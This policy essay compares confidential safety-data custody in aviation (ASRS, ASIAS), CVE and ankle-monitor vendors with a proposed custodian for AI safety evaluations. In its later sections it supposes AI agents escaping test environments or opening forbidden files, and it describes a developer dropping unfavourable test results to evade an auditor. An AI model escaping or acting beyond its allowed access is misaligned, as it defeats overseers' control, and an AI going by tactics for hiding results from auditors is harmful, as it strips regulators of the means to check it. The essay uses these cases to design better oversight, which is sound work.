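Aviation is the best evidence that private custody of safety data can work, despite the failures of monitoring vendors. Contractors have handled confidential reports from American pilots for 50 years, and the non-profit MITRE has held airlines' flight data since 2007.

### How a pilot's report reaches NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation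 Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975 and asked NASA to receive the reports, because NASA neither punishes pilots nor investigates accidents. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

Suppose a pilot misreads a clearance and descends 1,000 feet too low, without consequence. She describes the mistake on a form, with her name and address on a strip at the top, and sends it to NASA. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. If they spot a hazard, such as a confusing chart, they send an alert without her name to an organisation that can fix it. They may also phone her with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it to her, keeping no copy. The analysts remove anything else that could identify her, and NASA destroys the original report.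 The analysts add selected reports to a public database. The reports they added made up about 7 percent of the total in 2018, according to the pilots' association AOPA.

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for her report, and a federal regulation bars it from using the report to punish her. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency can still act if it learns of the mistake another way, for example from a controller. But it will waive any fine or licence suspension if the mistake was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. She must also have had no violations in the previous five years, and must use the stamped strip to prove that she filed within 10 days of the mistake or of when she should have noticed it.

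These protections don't cover reports of crimes or accidents, which NASA passes on with names attached. It sends crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accident reports to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents.

### The company that handles the reports

NASA manages ASRS, but the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton operates it from the firm's own site in Sunnyvale, California. The current contract, which NASA values at up to $38.4 million, could run until April 2029 and also covers a similar system for railways. According to Flying magazine, another contractor, Battelle, ran ASRS when it opened. Booz Allen Hamilton (2016) dates its own involvement to 2004. ASRS therefore resembles outsourced electronic monitoring in that a private contractor runs the system for a public agency.

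ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. The FAA states that nobody has breached its confidentiality under NASA's management, and *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an abstract written when the total was 1.4 million, makes the same claim. Both agencies want pilots to trust the system, and a leak might go undetected. Still, ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, which would be surprising if pilots had heard of colleagues it had exposed. ASRS also has little to leak, because it returns the strips and destroys the originals.

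The contractor has better incentives than a monitoring vendor. Pilots don't pay Booz Allen and can't dismiss it, so it loses nothing by passing on bad news. NASA also bars the system's analysts and managers from having ongoing jobs with the FAA or airlines. The contract reimburses the company's costs and adds a fixed fee, so Booz Allen, unlike the private owner in Hart and colleagues' model, wouldn't profit by hiring cheaper analysts. It also has little reason to save money, but if NASA spent the full $38.4 million over five years and received 10,000 reports a month, each report would cost about $64.

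Continuity is less certain. The procurement news site OrangeSlices AI reported in *Contract Award* that the current contract attracted only one bidder. Linda Connell, a former director of ASRS, once told InvestigateWest that the system had been "flat-funded since 1997" although the number of reports kept breaking records.

ASRS is good evidence that a contractor can keep a secret for decades. It is much weaker evidence that a custodian would preserve proof of wrongdoing, because ASRS earns trust partly by destroying the original reports. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have to keep its evidence.

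### Airlines' flight data at MITRE

The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) comes closer to custody of raw evidence. The FAA and the industry launched it in 2007 to find dangerous patterns that no airline could see in its own records. According to FAA (2020), airlines wouldn't share sensitive data until the programme had rules for protecting it and removing identities. MITRE, as a "trusted third party", helped write those rules. By 2020 the programme could draw on more than 31 million digital flight records and 500,000 safety reports.

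Each airline signs an agreement with MITRE and removes the names of its crew and company before sending data. MITRE encrypts and removes details such as an aircraft's tail number, then combines the flight recordings with radar tracks and written reports. A board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions had to approve every analysis. One study looked at why cockpit terrain alarms were going off unnecessarily in Northern California, and its findings helped identify other places with the same problem.

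The programme's rules, as ASIAS now states them, limit use of the data to finding and reducing system-wide safety problems and forbid punitive use. Each contributor owns its data, and no other participant can open it directly. In return, airlines can compare their own operations with an anonymous industry average.

Official audits found that airlines trusted the programme but that the FAA made limited use of the results. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) reported that membership had grown from 11 airlines to 44, but ASIAS had flight recordings for only about 41 percent of airline operations. One airline captured just 60 to 75 percent of its recordings each month because it had too few maintenance staff to download them. MITRE could spot such gaps but could only ask the airline to fill them.

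FAA inspectors couldn't use the confidential data to oversee airlines. In the auditors' survey, 216 of the 292 inspectors and analysts who knew something about ASIAS thought that national trends would improve their work. Trends needn't identify an airline, so the FAA could probably have shared them without breaching confidentiality. It had planned to give some staff access in 2010, but postponed this to the end of 2015. In a follow-up audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2021) found that the programme covered 99 percent of airline operations, but inspectors still had no access to national trends. The FAA also lacked a robust way to prioritise analyses.

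On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. According to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the available data had shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and planes near the airport, but the FAA hadn't analysed it sufficiently or acted in time. The encounters were also hard to count. NTSB's *Safety Data and SMS Presentation* (2026) notes that later estimates conflicted with the first ones, which came from ASIAS. The NTSB's finding of probable cause included the FAA's failure to regularly review helicopter routes and data. As in Orange County with Sentinel's monthly reports, the information existed, but the public body responsible for safety didn't make good use of it.

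### The contract behind the list of software flaws

MITRE also runs CVE, a public list that gives each known software flaw a number. If a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker, the researcher and the companies that sell security tools can all use the same number for it. Hundreds of organisations assign the numbers, including software companies that number flaws in their own products. A researcher who disagrees with a company's decision can dispute it within the programme. The researcher already has the evidence, unlike an outsider who suspects an AI developer of hiding a bad test result.

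The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, pays MITRE to run the CVE programme. On 15 April 2025, Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice president, warned CVE's board that MITRE's contract to operate and modernise the programme would expire the next day. He said a break in service could harm national vulnerability databases, security tools and the response to attacks. CISA used an option to extend the contract that night, reportedly for 11 months, and the service continued without a break.

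Existing records were in little danger because anyone could download them. The risk was to new numbers and to coordination between the organisations that assign them. By contrast, the South Carolina courts may have had no copy of the location history when Divine Providence GPS lost its supplier.

Some CVE board members responded by announcing a non-profit foundation, arguing that a list used worldwide shouldn't depend on one government sponsor. In September 2025, CISA set out a different plan, to lead the programme more actively and consider other sources of funding. MITRE's competence wasn't the cause of the scare, so a better custodian wouldn't have prevented it. Earlier notice might have helped, for example through a contract term requiring CISA to announce six months ahead whether it would renew.

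### Why the railway version struggled

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) examined incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, rail, nuclear power and healthcare. They call ASRS the gold standard for voluntary reporting. They attribute its success to anonymity, the limits on enforcement and the FAA's early efforts to involve the industry, whereas the usual explanation is that pilots trust NASA.

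The Confidential Close Call Reporting System copied the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. NASA runs both systems, and Booz Allen operates them under the same contract, so the difference in results can't be due to the custodian alone, and companies also need a reason to take part.

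Compulsory reporting is an alternative. Wei and Heim cite research finding that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1 percent after states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general. Some of those laws exempted encrypted data, and companies didn't report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. The exemption, like Louisiana's list of four reportable events, let companies withhold information the public needed.

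Wei and Heim found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, because the two aims call for different designs. A company won't volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. Wei and Heim doubt that the FAA's voluntary approach would transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and the industry has almost no unions to help run reporting schemes, as unions do in aviation. An overly close relationship between developers and officials could also lead the regulator to serve the industry.

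### Hiding one developer among five

Removing a pilot's name protects the pilot's identity because thousands of other pilots could have written the same report. If each detail in a report halves the number of possible authors, a reader would need about 13 details to pick out one report from the 10,000 that ASRS receives in a month. Two or three details would be enough to identify one of five very large AI developers. A rival among the five could also rule itself out, and would then need only two details to identify which of the other four wrote the report.

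Removing those details would often make the report useless. A pilot can leave out her name and still say which chart confused her. But if an AI system escapes from a test environment, other developers need to know how the environment worked and what the model could do. Those facts may reveal whose model it was. An employee who reports such an event confidentially could also be identified, because the developer may know that only six people saw the test.

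Averages give AI developers some protection, but less than they give airlines, because there are fewer developers. If five developers average 12 near misses per million agent sessions, one whose own figure is 8 can work out that the other four average 13. With only two developers, each could calculate the other's exact figure. With about 40 airlines, an airline that subtracts its own figure learns very little about any of the others.

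An AI custodian could instead keep the developer's name and restrict what officials may do with the report, since waiving a penalty doesn't require anonymity. But the FAA's conditions for a waiver would exclude many of the cases that matter most. A developer that knowingly ran tests with a forbidden internet connection wouldn't qualify, because the violation was deliberate. If an escaped model broke into another company's servers, that might count as an accident or a crime, either of which would also disqualify the developer. So would a violation in the past five years, which a company with thousands of employees is more likely to have on its record than one pilot is. Looser conditions would let a developer escape punishment for serious negligence by reporting it.

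| Scheme | Who pays the holder | Who supplies the data | What suppliers gain | What the holder keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | FAA and NASA | Thousands of individuals each month | Waiver of some penalties | Anonymous records; it destroys the originals |
| ASIAS | FAA | About 40 airlines, plus other operators | Comparison with the industry average | Flight data and reports without identities |
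| CVE | CISA | Hundreds of organisations and many researchers | A shared number for each flaw | Public records |
| IVO under the FRONTIER Act | The developer | A few very large developers | Compliance with the law | Reports and supporting evidence for five years |

In the three existing schemes, the companies and people who supply the data don't control the holder's income. A common levy would likewise keep developers from controlling an IVO's income. Congress can't change how few frontier developers there are, though, and investigating a severe incident requires a named company and preserved evidence. In aviation, the NTSB and the FAA handle those cases and can investigate without relying on an anonymous report.

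The ASRS model suits companies that use AI agents better than it suits frontier developers. There are far more of these companies, so a bank could report that an agent had tried to open a forbidden file without readers easily guessing which bank. They may also have many near misses to report. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. SAFE, the industry draft modelled on ASRS, could collect these reports while a separate body kept the evidence from severe incidents. But the record of the railway system suggests that companies would stop taking part unless they saw their reports lead to repairs.

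## How far the comparison holds

The argument against private custody of AI safety data runs from the failures of monitoring vendors to a prediction:

1. Monitoring vendors failed because of the way public bodies outsourced the work. A private company held the records and judged them, and officials could not easily see or punish its mistakes.
2. A third-party custodian of AI safety data would be in the same position.
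3. The custodian would therefore fail in the same ways.

Each premise is only partly true. Even if both were entirely true, the conclusion would be only probable, because contractors have run aviation's confidential reporting system for decades without a known breach.

### Failures that outsourcing doesn't explain

In Los Angeles County in 2013, Sentinel supplied the GPS devices, but county probation officers received the alerts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *GPS monitoring alerts overwhelm probation officers* (2014), some officers arrived at work to find more than 1,000 new alerts, because the county emailed every alert to everyone who supervised a person on GPS. The county had also marked more than 4,800 places, such as schools and parks, as forbidden zones, so a single train ride could set off ten alerts. One overnight log showed 135 alerts from 65 people, and no officer responded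 to any of them. The county stopped the group emails that November, but the system still sent more than 20,000 messages a month. Sentinel's faulty devices made the problem worse, but the county had set the zones and the email policy.

Officials sometimes told a company to hold alerts back. Federal probation officers in Syracuse, New York, asked the company to call them only when an alert lasted more than five minutes. *Some ankle bracelet alarms go unchecked* (Caruso and Riccardi, 2013) reports that the officers then missed 46 alerts in nine weeks from a man facing child pornography charges, including one set off when he removed the device. He later raped a child and killed her mother.

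Budgets matter too. Tennessee closed its 24-hour screening centre in 2011 to save money, after its legislature had more than doubled the number of sex offenders who had to wear monitors. State auditors later examined the records of 68 people and found that officers had failed to clear or confirm 80 percent of 11,347 alerts over ten months. The officers averaged 40 cases each, compared with a recommended 25.

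Courts can also choose to disregard some of what a vendor records. Until January 2026, Cook County's court didn't treat an absence of less than 48 hours as a major violation. It then cut the threshold to three hours (Circuit Court of Cook County, 2026), and the number of people it reported as missing rose, although the vendor's data showed no matching rise in alarms. The vendor's system had presumably been recording the shorter absences already. But a stricter rule doesn't ensure an arrest. CBS News reports that a man accused of killing a Chicago police officer was already on the court's list of missing people when he allegedly robbed a shop before the officer's death.

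Wisconsin offers something close to a direct test of outsourcing, because BI supplies the devices but about 96 state employees handle the alerts. The Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism's *State GPS Monitoring Has Huge Problems* found that the devices produced more than 260,000 alerts in May 2017 and that staff sorted 81,000 of them by hand. The state's monitoring centre issued 52 arrest warrants that month, 13 of them for people whose equipment was having technical trouble around the same time. Cody McCormick spent about three days in jail and lost his job because his device couldn't get a phone signal at his grandmother's rural home, although the police had found him where he was supposed to be. A department spokesman told the journalism center that "there is no such thing as a 'false alert'", since the law requires continuous tracking. In Massachusetts, where probation staff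 also run the monitoring centre, the youth-justice group CfJJ similarly reports that defective technology often causes technical violations.

Outsourcing better explains missing and unreliable records. Sentinel's contract required it to log every false alarm and malfunction. According to the Los Angeles Times' *One in four GPS devices on criminals in L.A. County were faulty* (2013), county investigators found such records for only three of 139 people before July 2013, and none for 87 people after that. With those logs, the county might have discovered the problems much sooner, but it had also skipped the monthly reviews of Sentinel that the law required.

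Eleven years later, Los Angeles detectives served a search warrant on a different vendor, Securus, for a robbery suspect's location history. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. man wearing GPS ankle monitor is accused of a robbery string* (2024), a Securus analyst replied that the company couldn't certify any of its data for the period. The county was paying Securus around $350,000 a month.

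Splitting the work among several companies can make it hard to find out who is responsible. In Cook County, the sheriff's staff made the final decisions, while one company supplied the devices, another ran the call centre and a third handled repairs. Cook County's *Electronic Monitoring Review* (2022) found that even social workers who spent hours each week arranging permission for clients to leave home often didn't know who was responsible for approving it. Sometimes the call centre failed to upload an employer's documents, and the client then faced a false violation. Chapman and Frazier's *False alarms* reports that the call-centre company said it couldn't separate its calls to people in the sheriff's programme from its other calls, so nobody knew how many calls those people received.

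Public agencies can keep poor records too. In the federal courts, public officers investigate monitoring alerts with help from a contractor. GAO's *Pretrial Supervision* (2023) found that the courts' administrative office didn't fully track what caused the most serious alerts. By December 2025, the office hadn't completed any of GAO's four recommendations.

The first premise is therefore true mainly of the records. Outsourcing made it harder for officials to learn what had happened and to prove it, but it doesn't explain why so many public employees ignored the alerts they received. Better vendors might not have prevented the crimes either. A research summary by the pretrial justice project APPR (2023) found no clear association between location monitoring and better pretrial outcomes. For AI, this means giving the archive to a government agency instead of a private company wouldn't be enough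 if the agency had too few people to read it.

### Why most alerts are false

Arithmetic partly explains alert overload. Let *p* be the share of monitored people who break a rule on a given day, *s* the chance that the system detects it, and *f* the chance that it flags someone who has complied. The share of flagged people who broke a rule is then *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a programme monitors 1,000 people, ten of whom break a rule each day, and the system catches nine of them. The 15 percent in the first row of the table comes from Cook County, where University of Chicago researchers found that the county's system falsely flagged that share of participants each day. The other numbers are invented.

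| Compliant people wrongly flagged each day | False flags | Real violations flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 149 | 9 | 94% |
| 5% | 50 | 9 | 85% |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 52% |

Even if a system wrongly flagged only 1 percent of compliant people a day, about half its alerts would be false. The researchers estimated that 80 percent of the GPS vendor's alerts in Cook County were false. That is lower than the 94 percent in the table, perhaps because more than one person in a hundred broke a rule on a typical day.

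Serious violations seem uncommon. In the sheriff's programme, 88 percent of people never went missing from an approved location. In New Mexico, according to the Albuquerque Journal, courts issued arrest warrants for rule-breaking against 268 of the 4,782 people placed on monitors before trial in 2023 and 2024. The New Mexico count leaves out violations during most of the working day.

Better devices would reduce false alerts, but many of these alerts have causes the vendor can't control. In GAO's survey of 79 chief federal pretrial officers, 68 called connection problems from poor phone service a moderate or extreme challenge, and 63 said the same of defective equipment.

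The people wearing the monitors suffer much of the harm. Shannon Ross told Chapman and Frazier that officers came to his Chicago home more than 20 times in about a year and a half, and that his children saw them handcuff him. He began filming himself in his room to prove he was there. He was eventually found not guilty of the gun charge. Another man, Michael Matthews, went back to jail after a judge revoked his bond. His lawyer told WTTW News that the judge had refused to watch videos showing Matthews at home at the time of the alleged violations (*Designed to Reduce Cook County Jail Population*).

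False alerts also harm the people monitoring is meant to protect. Advocates for domestic violence victims told Cook County's reviewers that victims received repeated false warnings that an abuser was nearby. In one case, police responding to a false alert banged on a victim's door in the middle of the night. Judges reportedly took real violations less seriously because there were so many errors.

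If only 6 percent of flags are real, a flag can justify a phone call but is weak grounds for an arrest. Software that scans AI agents' sessions for dangerous behaviour would have the same problem with false flags, because such behaviour is probably rare among millions of sessions. A custodian that forwarded every flag to a small government office could flood it with alerts, as happened in Los Angeles. Unlike probation officers, though, the office could often take a week to read the transcript of a finished test without keeping anyone in jail in the meantime.

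### A defendant and a developer

A person on a monitor has little power over the company that runs it. In *Electronic Prisons*, Weisburd, Khan and colleagues (2021) examined records from 101 agencies and found that the rules were often vague and that an uncharged battery could put someone back in jail. Fees and related costs could reach $5,000 a year.

A very large AI developer has lawyers, money and engineers who know its models better than any assessor does. Under the FRONTIER Act it would also choose and pay its IVO. It is therefore unlikely to suffer as Matthews did, but its IVO is more likely to be too lenient.

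An IVO would also have far fewer clients than a large monitoring vendor, perhaps only two or three developers. The IVO could study each of them closely, which no probation officer with 40 cases can do. But a vendor can discover a faulty type of device when hundreds fail in the same way. If one of an IVO's three clients reports half as many near misses as the others, the IVO can't tell from the numbers whether that developer is safer or less candid.

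Officers can check a location reading by knocking on the wearer's door, but only at the time of the reading. AI evaluations are often easier to repeat, because a second team can run the same prompts on a saved copy of the model. A claim that a model can't do something is much harder to check, because even if ten biologists fail to get dangerous instructions from it, an eleventh might succeed.

The harms differ too. A missed warning from an ankle monitor often endangers a particular person, such as Peggy Rayburn, whose family can ask what went wrong. The victims of a dangerous AI model might be strangers in several countries who don't know that a warning existed. A false warning about a model could cost its developer a great deal of money, but nobody would go to jail. Officials should therefore be more willing to investigate weak evidence about an AI model than to jail someone over a doubtful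 GPS reading.

### Tests that leave no record

An ankle monitor takes readings whether or not its wearer wants it to. The wearer can wrap it in foil or let the battery die, but the system will usually show that it has lost contact. In August 2024, Los Angeles County could count 231 defendants whose monitors had dead batteries, even though it didn't know where they all were.

A developer has more control, because it decides which tests to run and what to save. Suppose it plans 20 hacking tests of a new model. After 12 of them, the scores are close to the level at which its safety framework requires stronger security. The developer stops, changes the model's instructions, runs 20 new tests that produce lower scores, and sends only the new results to the custodian. Every file in the archive would be genuine and every hash would match, but nothing would show that the first 12 tests took place.

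To correct this kind of omission, any custodian would need a source of information besides the archive, such as the developer's staff or its computing bills. If a cloud company had billed the developer for 900 hours of evaluation and the transcripts accounted for only 600, an assessor could ask about the other 300. This check would work less well for a developer that owned its data centres, because it would produce the computing records itself.

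A published framework can also help an assessor notice missing results. Officials in Baton Rouge could spot the addresses missing from DTS's system because they had the protective order. Likewise, an assessor can notice that a test's results are missing only if the framework included a commitment to run that test.

The most reliable remedy is for the assessor to choose and run some of the tests itself. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving auditors this kind of freedom, along with access to staff and to records of how a developer uses its computing power. They note that developers can now substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. But the top two of their four AI Assurance Levels, including the one designed to withstand a deceptive developer, weren't yet feasible when they wrote.

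The second premise therefore fails in an important respect. A custodian would know less about its client than a monitoring vendor knows about a defendant, because the client would create most of the data.

### A lost log and a false accusation

Two invented cases show how these differences would affect an IVO that made a serious mistake.

In the first case, an AI agent escapes from a developer's test system on 1 June. The IVO copies the logs but loses them a week later when a storage upgrade goes wrong. Officials ask for the logs on 20 June.

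If a vendor lost a man's location history, the county might have no other copy. If an IVO lost AI safety data, the developer should still have the originals, and if the IVO had already sent officials the hashes, they could tell whether the developer had changed anything. The loss might then cause only a short delay.

But if the IVO told the developer about the loss before it told officials, the developer would know it had the only copy of the logs. It could delete them and blame a routine clean-up, and prosecutors would then have to prove its motive. The IVO might not object if it had approved the test system in May and the logs showed it should have noticed the flaw. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring IVOs to report any loss of data to the Under Secretary first and developers to preserve their logs after an incident.

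In the second case, an IVO reports that a model already on sale gives working instructions for making a pathogen. The Secretary of Commerce blocks the model for the full 45 days of a provisional order. The instructions then turn out to contain an error that makes them useless. If lost sales come to $20 million a week, the IVO's mistake costs the developer about $129 million.

That is a serious harm, and customers who depend on the model would also suffer. But the developer could ask for a hearing and repeat the test in front of officials within days. Matthews's lawyer says prosecutors had the video of him at home in December. They withdrew their petition only after WTTW reported on the case in March.

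The more lasting damage might be to the IVO's willingness to report. The developer could replace the IVO and might be able to sue it, because the IVO's immunity for catastrophic losses probably wouldn't cover sales lost to a false alarm. An IVO could therefore be sued for carelessly raising an alarm but not for carelessly missing a catastrophe, which is the wrong incentive. Congress could protect honest mistakes of both kinds or of neither. Brundage and colleagues also suggest giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. If the IVO sent officials its original finding along with the developer's objections, they could judge both.

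### Would custody help?

**Custody would repeat the gaps.** The best evidence for this view is Los Angeles County, where a 2013 audit exposed faulty devices and missing records. In 2024, despite the audit and a change of vendor, the police still couldn't get location data that they could use in court. An IVO would have another weakness, because its income would come from the few developers it assessed. If officials trusted its reports and stopped asking their own questions, they could end up knowing less than they do now.

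**Custody would narrow the gaps.** Supporters of this view can point out that the alternative to a flawed custodian is usually a developer that keeps its own records. Louisiana's vendors failed to report violations, but prosecutors could eventually count them because someone other than the defendant had the data. If Ashtin Ursin had kept his own location log, prosecutors would probably never have found a thousand violations. AI developers are now in roughly that position. Even a lenient custodian would make it harder for them to alter or delete data they had handed over, as long as officials could open the archive without the custodian's help. This is a strong argument for a second copy, but it doesn't justify letting the developer choose who holds it.

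**Custody would matter less than access.** The probation officers in Los Angeles had plenty of data and didn't read it, and aviation regulators made too little use of the flight data that a contractor held for them. An AI developer can also leave the most important test out of the archive or never run it. Skilled assessors who can choose their own tests and question staff may find dangers that no stored file would reveal. But if they can't keep copies, then once the developer ends their access they may be unable to prove what they saw.

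Access is better for discovering a danger, while custody is better for proving later that the developer knew about it. If Congress could pay for only one, it should probably choose access, because an archive can't help officials prove something nobody recorded. But once an assessor has access, keeping a secure copy of what it reads would add relatively little to the cost.
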